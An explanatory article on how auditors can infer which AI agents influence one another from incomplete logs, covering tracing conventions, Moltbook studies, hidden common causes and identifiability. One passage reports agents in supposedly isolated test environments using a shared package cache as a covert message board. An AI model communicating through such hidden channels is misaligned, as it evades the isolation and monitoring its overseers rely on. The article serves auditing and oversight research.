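# Inferring which AI agents influence one another from incomplete logs

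## Agents, logs and what counts as influence

Influence inference for AI agents means trying to work out, from records of what a set of agents did, which of them change one another's behaviour. An AI agent here is a program that uses a large language model to act over many steps. At each step the model receives some text and chooses an action, such as running a search, editing a file or messaging another agent, and the result becomes part of its next input. Companies run these agents in groups, and agents from different companies interact on shared platforms. An operator may want to know which agent spread an error through a group. An auditor may have to decide whether two purchasing agents coordinated their bids or merely read the same price list.

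The records are almost always incomplete. Some agents appear in the data under analysis (*logged agents*), while others act on the same system but do not appear (*unlogged agents*). A *hidden common cause*, which statisticians also call a *latent confounder*, is anything unrecorded that affects two logged agents, such as an unlogged agent, a human operator or a shared base model. Statisticians developed their methods for this problem mostly on other data, such as gene activity and economic series, so it is an open question how well they work for agents.

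### What a log holds

Agent logging borrows from the tracing of ordinary distributed software. It records each operation as a *span*, with a start time, an end time, a status and some context. *$A^2E$* (2026), which describes an auditing engine for agents, explains that the spans of one run share a trace identity and that parent–child links show which operation led to which. A run therefore forms a tree, with the whole task at the top and the model calls and tool calls further down. The fault-detection study *When Agentic Executions Fail* (2026) recorded spans for agent activity, model calls, tool calls, memory and delegation between agents, and a typical run produced tens to a few hundred spans.

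The closest thing to a common format comes from OpenTelemetry, an open-source project for software monitoring. Its *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans* (April 2026 version) require the operation name and the model provider. They also call for agent and conversation identifiers where these exist, and recommend recording token counts. Model inputs, model outputs and system instructions are opt-in, with a warning that these may contain sensitive information. A log that follows the defaults might therefore show that a particular agent called a particular model at 14:02 and used 180 output tokens, but not the text of the messages or instructions. The listed operations include retrieval but not writing to memory, so a memory write appears as a generic tool call, if it appears at all.

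This vocabulary is still changing. Greptime (2026), a database vendor, lists additions up to May 2026 for workflows and for the Model Context Protocol, a standard way of connecting models to outside tools. Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the conventions moved to their own repository in June and had no official release there as of 21 August. Two operators who both follow the conventions may well have different fields in their logs.

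Some systems log only part of the text. The tracing design in *Observability and Fault Injection for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems in Software Engineering* (2026) allows a short preview of each prompt and a SHA-256 hash, a fixed-length fingerprint of the text. An auditor can use the hash to check whether two agents received exactly the same prompt. The hash can't show whether two prompts were similar, because changing one character produces a completely different hash.

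### Where the records stop

Gaps occur even within one organisation's logs. *Autonomous Multi-modal Agents for ITOps Observability* (2026) describes a system in which five agents each write their own log, so following a request means joining the logs of every agent it reached. Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026) reviewed 90 studies in *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* and found that, across the field, logging tools record a single agent's activity in detail but capture interactions between agents less consistently. The remedy is for the sender to attach its trace identifier to the message and for the receiver to restore it. This works while both sides run compatible software, but an outside supplier or competitor has no particular reason to cooperate.

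Moltbook, a forum for AI agents that opened in January 2026, illustrates how incomplete an outsider's data can be. Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues (2026), in *Let There Be Claws*, collected 20,040 posts and 192,410 comments from its first twelve days. The public interface returned at most 100 comments per post, so the busiest threads lost the most data. It left out replies to comments and gave vote totals without identifying the voters. Account verification was weak or absent, so the public record could not be used to determine how much of an agent's behaviour came from a human prompting it. Another Moltbook study, *Interaction Theater* (2026), had no access to the agents' system prompts, models or configurations. If someone had typed the same instruction into fifty agents' settings, it would not appear in either dataset.

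Shared files and web pages are the other large gap in the logs. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists documents, code repositories and task queues among the places where one agent leaves something and another picks it up. Biologists studying insects named this arrangement *stigmergy*. Such a channel can arise without anyone planning it. *Unprompted coordination through shared memory in LLM agents* (Abrahamsson, Waseem and colleagues, 2026) describes an incident in July 2026 in which agents in OpenAI test environments that were supposed to be isolated from one another turned a shared cache of software packages into a message board. Because the agents communicated through the cache, a log of direct messages between them would have been empty. Investigators from the evaluation group METR counted roughly 1,200 agents on the board within a week.

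### Three things called an edge

Network diagrams of agents join pairs of them with lines, or edges, and the word covers three different relations.

A *recorded message* is a log entry showing that agent A sent something to agent B, or that B opened something A wrote. There is a *statistical dependence* between A and B when knowing what A did improves a guess about what B did. A has *influence* on B if altering A's behaviour while leaving everything else alone would change B's behaviour. An *influence graph* has agents as its nodes and an arrow A → B wherever A influences B. The arrow is a *direct edge* when the influence passes through no other agent in the graph, so whether an edge is direct depends on which agents the graph includes. If A influences B through a relay agent, the edge is direct in a graph that omits the relay and indirect in one that includes it.

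Auditors usually care about influence, but a log does not contain it. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states that a log records that an agent produced a message, "never that the outcome would have differed without it". The paper also does not treat order in time as a relation, since one step can follow another without depending on it.

Experimenters can get at influence by forcing a change. Shen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Information Propagation Effects of Communication Topologies in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, started from a communication graph, the list of who may receive whose messages, and then made one agent produce a manipulated output. In their notation do(Oᵢ := Ôᵢ) means that the experimenter sets agent i's output to Ôᵢ, whatever the agent would have produced by itself. They scored the agent 1 if the group's final answer flipped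 between right and wrong and 0 if it did not. An agent may have many outgoing links and still score 0 on most questions. (Their score concerns the group's answer, so it measures an agent's influence on the outcome and not on any particular colleague.)

An experiment by Abrahamsson and colleagues shows that agents can influence each other without exchanging messages, and that a recorded link can leave the answer unchanged. Four agents each received a short arithmetic task and access to a key–value store, a simple table of named entries. The prompt presented the store as belonging to the agent's own workspace, but all four agents shared it. Two of the agents each held half of one problem. One had the number 861298, whose digits add up to 34, and the other had a number whose digits add up to 39. The correct answer for both was the product of the two sums, 1326. No prompt mentioned other agents,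 and the agents had no way to send messages.

Both agents nevertheless submitted the right product in 49 of 50 runs, and in 47 of 50 when a colleague rebuilt the experiment independently. Each had saved its half in the shared store, looked again and found the missing number. When Abrahamsson and colleagues gave each agent a private store with an identical interface, the count fell to 0 of 50 in both the original and the rebuilt experiment. This intervention shows that the agents influenced each other by the strict definition, although neither sent the other anything. The only recorded link was a read of the shared store, which can be identified as a link only if the log also records who wrote each entry.

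The run that produced 1326 also contains the opposite case, in which an agent read another's result but didn't change its answer. The other two agents had unrelated problems and happened to save their results under the same name, so one of them read back 77 where it had written 52. It noted that "the cached 77 is incorrect" and submitted 52. A list of who read whose entries would still show a link between these two agents.

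The same thing seems to happen on a large scale on Moltbook. *Does Socialization Emerge in AI Agent Society?* (Li, Li and Zhou, 2026) tested whether agents' own posts moved closer in meaning to a post after they commented on it. It compared each agent's posts before and after the comment, in windows of, for example, twenty posts, and used random posts from the same day as a baseline. The average shift was about zero, similar to the baseline. This is decent evidence that commenting on a post does not pull an agent's later posts towards its subject. It is weaker evidence for the paper's broader claim of "interaction without influence", because the comment itself would presumably have been different under a different post.

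An auditor can skip most of the statistics if the log holds the complete input of every model call and the origin of every piece of that input. A language model's output depends on its weights, its input text and the randomness of sampling, so text that never reached agent B's input cannot have influenced B directly. The auditor can therefore read the candidate direct edges off the log and test each one by replaying B's call with the corresponding piece of input removed. The need for origins is easy to overlook. In the shared-store experiment, the entries carried no author, so an agent's own log would list the number 39 as coming from its workspace, and the auditor would need a record of all writes to the store to find out who put it there. Statistical inference is needed when contents are missing, origins are unknown or some of the agents are unlogged.

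### From text to variables

Statistical methods take numbers, usually in a table with one column per agent and one row per hour or per run, so someone must first convert the log into that form. Fournier, Limonad and David, in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, did the first step of this conversion for a three-agent calculator that they ran 290 times on the same formula. They reduced each run to a list of tool calls, each with its agent, tool and timestamp, and searched the timestamps for dependencies. Other common ways to represent log data are a count of actions per hour, a yes-or-no indicator for whether a step failed, and a score from an *embedding*, which is a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that texts of similar meaning get similar lists.

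These choices change the graph, sometimes drastically. Price and colleagues built two networks from the same Moltbook data. In the first, an edge joined two agents that had posted in the same sub-forum. This gave about 32 million edges among 10,191 agents, or roughly three in five of all possible pairs, because of one large general forum. In the second, an edge ran from a commenter to the author of the post, so it has at most 192,410 edges, one for each comment collected, and only about 1% of them were reciprocated. Neither network is wrong, but the co-posting network is closer to a map of shared surroundings and would badly mislead anyone who took it for a map of influence.

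Measures of text similarity also disagree. *Interaction Theater* notes that two comments on the same topic can share no content words, so a word-overlap score would be zero even though their embeddings may be close. The time window matters too. If B reacts to A within two minutes, hourly counts still show that their activity is related, but not who acted first. If A's influence changes only the tone of B's replies, counting the replies will not detect it.

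### Common causes, chains and colliders

Suppose a company runs four logged agents at its support desk. A sorts complaints and passes them to B, which drafts replies. D screens payments and passes the doubtful ones to C, which issues refunds. B and C exchange nothing. Both, however, take instructions from H, an orchestrator (an agent that directs the work of others) which a supplier runs and which leaves no record in the company's logs. The variables are actions per hour, and the influence graph is

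A → B ← H → C ← D

This is a *directed graph*, meaning nodes with arrows between them. H is a common cause of B and C. When H asks for speed, both get busier, so their counts rise and fall together although neither affects the other. An analyst who could see H would compare only hours with the same instruction, and the dependence between B and C would disappear. B and C are *conditionally independent* given H, which means that once H is known, B gives no further information about C. The company cannot make this comparison, so if only B and C rise and fall together, it cannot tell whether H is driving both or B is influencing C.

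A and D make the example more hopeful. If there were no H and B passed work on to C, the graph would be a *chain*, A → B → C. Busy hours for A would then tend to be busy hours for C, and this dependence would disappear among hours in which B did the same amount of work. In the actual graph, A and C are unrelated overall because B is a *collider* on the path between them, a node where two arrows meet head to head. Holding B fixed makes A and C dependent. For example, if B was very busy in an hour when A sent few complaints, H's demand for speed is the likely explanation, so C was probably busy too.

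Suppose B = A + H + noise and C = D + H + noise, with every variable measured as a deviation from its average. Let A, D, H and the two noise terms be independent with variance 1. B and C then have variance 3 and covariance 1, so their correlation is 1/3. The correlation between A and C is 0, but it becomes −1/4 after adjusting for B. In the chain, the adjusted correlation would be 0, so an analyst can distinguish the two arrangements from the logged data even though H is invisible.

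Colliders can also mislead an auditor. Suppose A and C both influence B, and the auditor receives logs only from the hours in which B raised an alarm. The auditor has then unintentionally conditioned on B, and will find links between A and C that do not exist.

The general rule is called *d-separation*. A set S of other agents blocks a path between two agents if the path contains a member of S that is not a collider on that path, or a collider that is not in S and has nothing downstream of it in S. If S blocks every path between the two agents, they are independent given S. This direction, from graph to data, holds if each variable depends only on its direct causes and on noise that is independent of everything else, and if the graph contains every common cause, including H.

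Inferring the graph from the data requires a further assumption, *faithfulness*: every independence in the data comes from the structure of the graph, and none from effects that happen to cancel. This assumption can fail. Suppose B and C share a budget of model calls and B draws on it first, so that each extra action by B reduces C's total by a third of an action. This adds an arrow B → C to the graph. In the numbers above, H contributes a covariance of 1 between B and C, and the budget contributes −1/3 × 3 = −1. The total is 0, so an analyst who assumes faithfulness concludes that B and C are unconnected, even though B influences C and a hidden orchestrator drives both.

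Engineers often install quotas, rate limits and load balancers in agent systems to hold some quantity steady, which means making effects cancel. An exact balance that would be a coincidence in nature can therefore exist by design. An approximate balance can also hide an influence, because a test with three hundred hours of data cannot tell a correlation of 0.02 from zero.

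## Hidden common influences in real agent populations

The orchestrator in the support-desk example drove two of the four agents. In real populations, researchers have found hidden common causes that affect anywhere from a few agents to all of them. These are shared base models and training data, human operators, shared tasks and surroundings, and agents missing from the log. The measurements are best for shared models and most limited for missing agents.

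### Shared models and training data

Two agents that run on similar models tend to make the same mistakes, even with no contact between them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on Hugging Face's leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. Good models agree on most questions because both are right, so the study looked only at questions that both models got wrong and counted how often they chose the same wrong answer. On HELM this happened 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random picks among the three wrong options. On Hugging Face it happened 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random picks.

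The random baseline is probably too low, since some wrong answers are more plausible than others whichever model is answering. But agreement also varied with the models being compared. Models from the same company agreed on errors more often, by 6.6 percentage points on Hugging Face and 2.2 on HELM, and a shared architecture added 7.6 points on Hugging Face. Accuracy mattered more on HELM, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13.5 points more often than two average ones. One pair, from Google and the company Writer, gave the same wrong answer 99.87% of the time, although Kim and colleagues knew of no published connection between them. An auditor whose log lists the provider of each agent's model can't safely assume that agents with different providers are independent.

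Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, reports even higher figures, but they are harder to interpret. Spiro asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro for probabilities on 568 already resolved yes-or-no questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. The error was the forecast minus the outcome (1 for yes, 0 for no), and each pair of models' errors correlated at between 0.74 and 0.82.

Both errors contain the same outcome, so they can be correlated even when the forecasts are unrelated. Suppose two forecasters each drew a random number between 0 and 1, and half the questions resolved yes. The outcome has variance 1/4 and each random forecast adds 1/12, so the errors would have a correlation of (1/4)/(1/3) = 0.75, which is within Spiro's range. The models' average bias by subject is somewhat better evidence for shared training data. It resembled that of human forecasters from before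 ChatGPT existed, as it would if the models had learned from what people wrote, though the comparison covers only five subjects.

In *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026) give the cleanest separation between the effect of sharing a model and the effect of question difficulty. They gave four small open models a set of questions about common misconceptions, each with one right and one wrong answer, and ran every agent alone. The correlation in whether two agents answered correctly averaged 0.68 for agents on the same model and 0.40 for agents on different models. Both comparisons used the same questions, so difficulty can't explain the gap of 0.28. The 0.40 correlation between different models reflects both question difficulty and whatever the models have in common, such as training data.

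Some of the similarity arises late in training. Begin and colleagues compared versions of the open model Tulu 3 before and after preference optimisation, which trains a model towards the answers that raters preferred. The correlation between copies rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in the 8-billion-parameter version and from 0.47 to 0.75 in the 70-billion-parameter version. Instructions can reduce the similarity. When ten agents on one model received different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, their correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44.

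A short calculation turns these correlations into an *effective number* of independent agents. Suppose N agents make errors with the same variance σ², and every pair has correlation ρ. The average of the N errors has variance (Nσ² + N(N − 1)ρσ²)/N², because the sum contains N variances and N(N − 1) covariances. This simplifies to σ²(1 + (N − 1)ρ)/N. The average of M independent errors would have variance σ²/M, and setting the two equal gives

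M = N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

For ten copies of one model, with ρ = 0.68, M is 10/7.12, or about 1.4. For ten agents on different models, with ρ = 0.40, it is about 2.2. Adding more copies hardly helps, because M cannot exceed 1/ρ, which is about 1.5 for copies of one model. Begin and colleagues saw this in simulated prediction markets, where agents bet on the answers. Markets of 5 to 40 agents were right 66% to 70% of the time, no better than one agent.

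The number of correlated pairs is the bigger problem for inferring influence. Ten agents form 45 pairs, and if all ten run on one model and face the same questions, all 45 will be correlated even if no agent affects another. Agents in the prediction markets could see the current price, so they could influence one another through it. The errors of agents running the model Llama had a correlation of 0.70 in these markets, but most of that correlation was present without any contact, as it was 0.59 when each agent ran alone. The price may explain some of the difference, though the two set-ups differed in other ways too.

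These experiments measure correlation across questions, whereas log analysis usually measures it across hours or runs. The difference matters because a base model that stays the same throughout a log can't by itself make two agents' columns rise and fall together. It produces correlation by turning similar inputs into similar actions. If two agents on the same model handle unrelated work, their columns may be nearly independent until the provider updates the model, when both may change at once.

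### Human operators

A person who runs several agents can make them act together without any of them affecting another. In *The Moltbook Illusion*, Li (2026) tried to detect such people from the public records of Moltbook, a forum for AI agents. Li collected 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents over fourteen days. The agents ran on OpenClaw, an open-source framework whose *heartbeat* timer wakes an agent every few hours to check the forum. Li reasoned that an agent left to its timer would post at regular intervals, and that a person prompting it would make the intervals irregular.

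Li measured regularity by the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation of the gaps between an agent's posts divided by their average. Gaps of 4, 4, 5 and 3 hours give about 0.2, while gaps of 1, 1, 1 and 13 hours, which have the same average, give well above 1. Of the 9,838 agents with at least five posts, Li classed the 15.3% that scored below 0.5 as autonomous and the 54.8% that scored above 1 as human-influenced, and left the rest undecided. The other 82% of all agents had posted too little to be scored.

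Li had no list of agents known to be human-run, so the main check relied on an unplanned outage. A security breach took Moltbook offline on 31 January. Li says the outage lasted about 44 hours, although the start and end times in the paper are nearly 68 hours apart. The platform reset every agent's login token, and operators had to reconnect their agents by hand. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours after the restart, 87.7% had irregular timing, compared with 36.9% overall. Li takes this as confirmation that the irregular agents were the human-run ones.

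That conclusion doesn't follow. Reconnecting required a person, so agents with attentive operators were bound to return first. The order of return shows which operators fixed a login quickly, but those operators may then have left their agents to run on timers.

The outage also distorts the score. Suppose an agent posts every 4 hours, and a 44-hour outage stretches one of its eleven gaps to 48 hours. Its average gap is then 8 hours and its coefficient of variation about 1.6, so Li's rule would class it as human-influenced. Li describes removing gaps of under a second but doesn't mention correcting for the outage. Agents that returned after the restart would have such a gap in their records, and later newcomers would not. This alone could account for much of the difference.

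The baseline is doubtful too. The 36.9% matches an earlier classification of 7,807 agents, but the fourteen-day figures give 54.8%, which shrinks the difference from 51 points to 33. Li also reports that the share of regular posters rose from 9.2% before the shutdown to 47.9% in the days after, and attributes the rise to timer-driven agents coming back first because they needed no manual reconfiguration. This is the opposite of the explanation for the first six hours.

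Promotional wording and similar content markers of human involvement had no significant association with timing (Cramér's V of 0.04 on a scale from 0 to 1). The type of account that owned the agent, another sign of human involvement, had an equally weak association with timing. Li interprets the three signals as separate dimensions of human influence, but it seems at least as likely that one or more of them doesn't measure human influence.

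There is also a more ordinary reason for irregular posting. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, found from archived copies of Moltbook's instruction files that the recommended interval changed from four hours to 30 minutes on 5 February, inside Li's observation period. An agent that obeyed perfectly, posting at every check for two days under each setting, would score about 1.2. Zerhoudi and colleagues also examined the 100 most active agents still running at the end of their own data. Of these, 99 were irregular, yet their typical gaps between actions were under four minutes and many were under one. No person was typing those prompts. (Their measure included comments and Li's did not, so the scores aren't strictly comparable.)

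Even a perfect version of Li's classifier would not answer the auditor's question. An operator is a common cause of dependence between logged agents only if that person drives at least two of them, and irregular timing doesn't show whether they do.

Li's evidence on four highly active accounts is much more useful. The accounts wrote 131,399 comments, or 32.4% of all those in the first part of the data, and 99.8% of their comments with readable timestamps fell on 5 February. There were 877 posts on which at least two of the four commented, and the median gap between their comments was 12 seconds. Four unrelated operators are unlikely to have picked the same day, so a common controller is the natural explanation. The timing alone doesn't prove it, since accounts that respond to the same list of new posts would also comment close together. Nor does the text of the comments point to a common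 controller, because it was more varied than that of typical commenters. An analyst who looked only at the timestamps might infer that the four accounts influenced one another, although a single script could have produced the whole pattern.

Ownership records don't reliably show which agents share an operator. Zerhoudi and colleagues linked agents to 106,916 handles on the social network X and found that 99.99% of the handles controlled exactly one agent. They concluded that the agents' platform had no coordinated operators of multiple agents. However, 71% of the handles had a default picture and no biography, as one would expect if some people had opened a new account for each agent. Researchers at the security firm Wiz, whom Li cites, found in the platform's exposed database that about 17,000 human accounts ran the 1.5 million agents then registered. The database records who ran each agent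 far more directly than the X handles do, but outside researchers would not normally have access to it.

### Shared tasks and surroundings

The outage is also an example of a shared environment. Every agent on Moltbook went silent at the same time and could return only after the restart, so anyone who compared hourly counts without knowing about the breach would find that almost every pair of agents was correlated.

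Moltbook's instruction files also reached many agents at once. An agent that installs the Moltbook extension fetches a checklist from the platform's server at each heartbeat and follows it. A log of posts and comments does not contain this checklist. Zerhoudi and colleagues recovered 41 archived snapshots of the platform's three instruction files and compared activity before and after six changes, using 1.3 million posts and 6.7 million comments from 40 days. On 8 February the platform limited new agents to 3 posts, 20 comments and one new community in their first 24 hours. New agents' average number of first-day actions fell from 32.9 to 4.0, while their posts fell only from 3.8 to 3.6. Around 1 March the platform introduced a new checklist with an instruction not to post merely because time had passed, and daily posts fell by 48%.

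These are comparisons over time without a control group, and two of them look weaker on inspection. After the platform banned cryptocurrency promotion in its general forum, daily cryptocurrency posts there fell by 83%. But their share of the forum fell only from 40.5% to 35.7%, which implies that all other posts fell by about 79%. Something else was reducing activity across the forum, and the ban added little to the drop in cryptocurrency posts. The first-day limits can't fully explain the drop in new agents' activity either. New agents still averaged more than the 3 posts allowed, while their other actions, mainly comments, fell from about 29 per agent to 0.4, far below the limit of 20 comments. An auditor can still address this kind of hidden cause by including archived instructions in the analysis as an extra variable.

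A more persistent influence is the feed, the list of posts that agents see when they check the forum. Li found that 85.9% of first contacts between two agents were comments on posts with fewer than ten upvotes, mostly new ones that the feed had just shown. According to Zerhoudi and colleagues, half of all first comments arrived within 55 seconds, and an automatic classifier found no argumentative connection between comment and post in 64.6% of cases. Many comments seem to depend on what happened to be at the top of the feed, so two agents that comment on the same posts may have nothing else in common.

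Published maps of Moltbook record who commented on or replied to whom. In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) built one with 22,021 agents and 209,504 edges. They ranked the agents by PageRank, a score that is high for nodes with many links from other high-scoring nodes, and called the top ones influential. Each edge runs from the commenter to the author, so the score measures attention received. If the author affected the commenter, the influence would run in the opposite direction. That influence would be weak if the commenter would have written much the same comment under whichever post came first.

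The maps differ even in their recorded links. In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, 12.9% of the edges had a matching edge in the opposite direction. Zerhoudi and colleagues found 3.3%, and *The Moltbook Illusion* reported 1.1%. The figures differ partly because *The Moltbook Illusion* counted only comments on posts, while the 12.9% also includes replies to comments, and partly because the three datasets cover different periods and different fractions of the comments. Li and colleagues, whose socialization study found that commenting did not shift an agent's later posts, also calculated PageRank separately for each day. The top-ranked agents kept changing, which is evidence against a stable set of influential agents.

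### Unlogged agents

The available numbers measure how much agent activity is missing from the logs, but not the effect of its absence. Li collected 447,043 comments, 11.6% of the 3.86 million that agents posted in the same fourteen days. Of the comments collected, 174,282 (39%) had a blank author field. Zerhoudi and colleagues collected far more, but the public interface cut off long threads, so they retrieved only 25,786 of the 99,463 comments listed for the most heavily discussed post.

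Any commenter missing from the logs could have prompted several logged agents to act. Researchers can't tell how often this happened, because the data omit those commenters. Controlled experiments can measure influence between agents directly, but they cover small groups in which the experimenter logs everyone.

How comments go missing can also create false links. After 5 February, Li collected comments mainly from posts that already had at least 20. Two agents that each comment often both help a post reach that threshold, so selecting posts this way conditions on a collider, as does keeping logs only from hours with an alarm.

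### Widespread and narrow causes

The number of agents a hidden cause affects matters as much as its strength. A *widespread* cause affects nearly all logged agents, and a *narrow* one affects only a few. The same kind of cause can be either, depending on whose log it is.

Outages, platform-wide instructions and busy seasons affect many agents at once in almost every population. A shared base model does the same in a company that runs all its agents on one model. On an open platform, base models more likely divide the agents into groups, with stronger correlation within groups than between them, as in Begin and colleagues' figures of 0.68 and 0.40. An outside observer may be unable to identify these groups. On Moltbook, only 1.5% of agents named their model in their profile.

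On open platforms, an operator usually influences only a few agents. The clearest case involved four accounts among some 22,000 agents. Inside a company, one team may write the instructions for every agent, in which case the operator influences all of them. Most unlogged agents probably influence only a few others, like the supplier's orchestrator that directs two support agents. A busy hub would be an exception. The best-connected agent in *The Rise of AI Agent Communities* had 16,879 links, so it was connected to at least 38% of the other agents even if every link ran both ways. If a log omitted that agent, much of the population could share the same hidden cause.

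Methods for finding influence differ in which hidden common causes they can handle. Some subtract the effects of a few widespread causes and look for direct links in what remains. Conditional-independence search relies on finding unrelated pairs of agents, so it works better when each hidden cause affects only a few agents.

In the support desk example, one widespread hidden cause can make a collider look like a chain. A and C were originally dependent only after adjusting for B, which marked B as a collider and ruled out the chain A → B → C. Now suppose a holiday rush, which the log does not record, adds the same random amount with variance 1 to the workloads of both A and D, and through them affects B and C. The correlation between A and C rises from 0 to 0.35, and after adjusting for B it is exactly 0. The chain would produce the same pattern, so an analyst who assumed no hidden causes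 could conclude that B influences C. The exact zero depends on the strengths chosen. With most other strengths, A and C would be dependent both before and after the adjustment, so the pattern that identified B as a collider would still be missing.

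## Why different influence graphs can produce the same log

The holiday rush misled an analyst who had wrongly ruled out hidden causes. But if an analyst allows for hidden causes, several influence graphs may fit the log equally well, even with only two agents.

### One correlation, many graphs

Let A and B be the hourly activity of two logged agents, and let H be a hidden common cause, such as the outside orchestrator's demand for speed. Suppose that

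A = aH + noise

B = bA + cH + noise

Here b is the direct effect of A on B, while a and c are the direct effects of H on each agent. The noise terms are independent of H and of each other. A, B and H all have variance 1, so the correlation of A and B is the average of A × B. Multiplying the second equation by A and averaging gives b from the first term, ac from the second and zero from the noise, so the correlation is b + ac.

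The log supplies only the sum. Four ways to reach 0.64 are:

| Direct effect b | Hidden cause | Correlation of A and B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | a = 0.8, c = 0.8 | 0 + 0.64 = 0.64 |
| 0.3 | a = 0.8, c = 0.425 | 0.3 + 0.34 = 0.64 |
| −0.1 | a = 0.8, c = 0.925 | −0.1 + 0.74 = 0.64 |
| 0.64 | none | 0.64 |

If the data are Gaussian, the averages, variances and correlation determine the whole distribution, so the four systems produce statistically identical logs. A quantity is *identifiable* if different values always imply different distributions of the logged data. Here we cannot identify whether the direct effect exists or what sign it has. We also cannot identify its direction, because A = 0.64B + noise gives the same correlation.

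More data makes the estimate of the correlation more precise but doesn't determine b. With 300 independent hours, a 95% confidence interval around a measured correlation of 0.64 runs from about 0.57 to 0.70, and with 30,000 hours it narrows to between 0.633 and 0.647. Even if the auditor knew that the correlation was exactly 0.64 and that a was exactly 0.8, b could be anything from −0.38 to 1.66.

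The graphs do imply different results if someone intervenes. If the operator throttled A so that its activity fell by one standard deviation, B's activity would stay the same under the graph in the first row, fall by 0.3 standard deviations under the second, rise by 0.1 under the third, and fall by 0.64 under the fourth.

### How strong a hidden cause must be

The log can still rule out some explanations. If A has no effect on B, their correlation is ac, where a and c are now H's correlations with the two agents. Neither can exceed 1, so a single hidden cause must have a correlation of at least 0.64 with each agent to explain the whole association. At least one must also reach 0.8, because the product of two smaller correlations would be below 0.64.

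If an auditor can show from deployment records that no hidden cause could correlate more than 0.3 with A, then b must lie between 0.40 and 0.88, and A does influence B, provided that B does not influence A. Any limit below 0.64 would establish the sign of b. However, the limit has to cover all the hidden causes together, because ten independent causes that each correlate only 0.253 with both agents would also produce a correlation of 0.64 between them.

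For yes-or-no events, statisticians use a similar argument called the Cornfield condition. *Generalized Cornfield conditions for the risk difference* (Ding and VanderWeele, 2014) states it for the relative risk, which is how many times more likely an outcome becomes. Suppose B fails three times as often in hours when A fails. A hidden outage could explain this only if it were more than three times as common in those hours and also more than tripled B's failure rate. *Sensitivity Analysis Without Assumptions* (2015) adds that at least one of these ratios must exceed 5.45.

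Passing both thresholds isn't always enough to explain the whole association. Two ratios r and s can account for a relative risk of at most rs/(r + s − 1). Ratios of 4 and 6 pass both thresholds, but they can account for at most 24/9, or about 2.7, which leaves part of the association unexplained.

A threshold of this kind specifies how strong a hidden cause would have to be. *A Bayesian Reinterpretation of Cornfield-Type Sensitivity Analysis* (2026) points out that the threshold does not show whether such a cause plausibly exists. The paper proposes a probability distribution over possible strengths, but the difficulty is then choosing that distribution.

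As a rough comparison for agents, Begin and colleagues report correlations without contact of 0.68 on a shared model and 0.40 on different models. A correlation of 0.64 is therefore weak evidence of influence if both agents run on the same model and do the same work. It would be stronger evidence if they ran on different models and did unrelated work.

### When similar agents link to each other

Examining only agents with a recorded link, on the grounds that influence needs a channel, can create an association where there was none.

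Suppose half the agents on a platform run on model P and half on model Q. Agents on P mention cryptocurrency on 70% of days and agents on Q mention it on 10%, whatever they read. Agents are four times as likely to follow an agent on their own model as one on the other model, so 80% of follow links join agents on the same model.

If the followed agent in a randomly chosen follow link mentioned cryptocurrency yesterday, it runs on P with probability 0.35/0.40, or 87.5%. The follower then runs on P with probability 0.875 × 0.8 + 0.125 × 0.2, or 72.5%, and mentions cryptocurrency today with probability 53.5%. If the followed agent did not mention it, the same calculation gives 31%. Followers seem to copy the agents they follow, although no agent in this example influences another. Among all pairs of agents, linked or not, the probability that one mentions cryptocurrency today is 40% whether or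 not the other mentioned it yesterday.

The association travels along this path:

followed agent's post ← its model → link ← follower's model → follower's post

The link is a collider, so selecting linked pairs opens the path. *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) makes this argument in general form. *Homophily* is the tendency of similar individuals to link, and *contagion* is influence that passes along links. If hidden traits affect both who links to whom and how each individual behaves, the effect of contagion cannot be identified without further assumptions. The path stays open even if we add a third individual, let the links change over time or assume that all effects are linear.

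Adjusting for the follower's earlier behaviour doesn't remove this confounding either, because yesterday's post in the example is only a noisy clue to the follower's model. *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (Ogburn, 2017) gives a human case in which the timing is also misleading. Two injured runners become friends because of their injuries. One gains weight within months and the other later in the year, so the first seems to have influenced the second. Their earlier weights would not have revealed the difference, because the injuries affected how their weight changed afterwards.

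A cleverer proposal uses one-way links, where one person names another as a friend but isn't named back. Christakis and Fowler, who studied the spread of obesity among friends, argued that similarity and shared surroundings should affect both people equally. They reasoned that if the first person's weight follows the named friend's more closely than the friend's follows theirs, the friend must be influencing them.

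Shalizi and Thomas built a simulation in which comparing the two directions of a friendship wrongly suggests influence. Each of 400 individuals had a hidden trait between 0 and 1, became acquainted mostly with similar people, and named one friend, preferring those near the middle of the range. The trait alone drove each person's behaviour over three time steps, so there was no contagion. In 5,000 runs, the regression coefficient in the expected direction of influence exceeded the reverse coefficient about 77% of the time, when a valid test would have given about 50%. Ogburn explains that Lee may be the person most like Pat even though somebody else is most like Lee. This lopsided similarity is probably common on agent platforms, where small accounts follow a few prominent ones.

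Shared surroundings can also produce a log that looks like influence. Ogburn describes two students in a neighbourhood where fast-food restaurants replace the grocery shop and the gym. Both gain weight, one sooner than the other, and their weight gain would be associated whether they became friends because they were neighbours or moved there because they were friends. A change in a platform's instructions could similarly lead agents to change their behaviour one after another, particularly if some check for instructions every half hour and others every four hours.

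### Reading influence into agent platforms

Two studies have tried to separate similarity from influence on Chirper.ai, a social network whose users are all language-model agents. In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) analysed 7 million posts by 32,000 agents. Agents were 1.91 times as likely to follow agents that were similar to them at the moment of following. The similarity between connected agents then grew about sixfold over a year, which they considered consistent with social influence. The same growth appeared among 4,805 agents that had no *backstory*, the opening prompt that gives an agent its personality.

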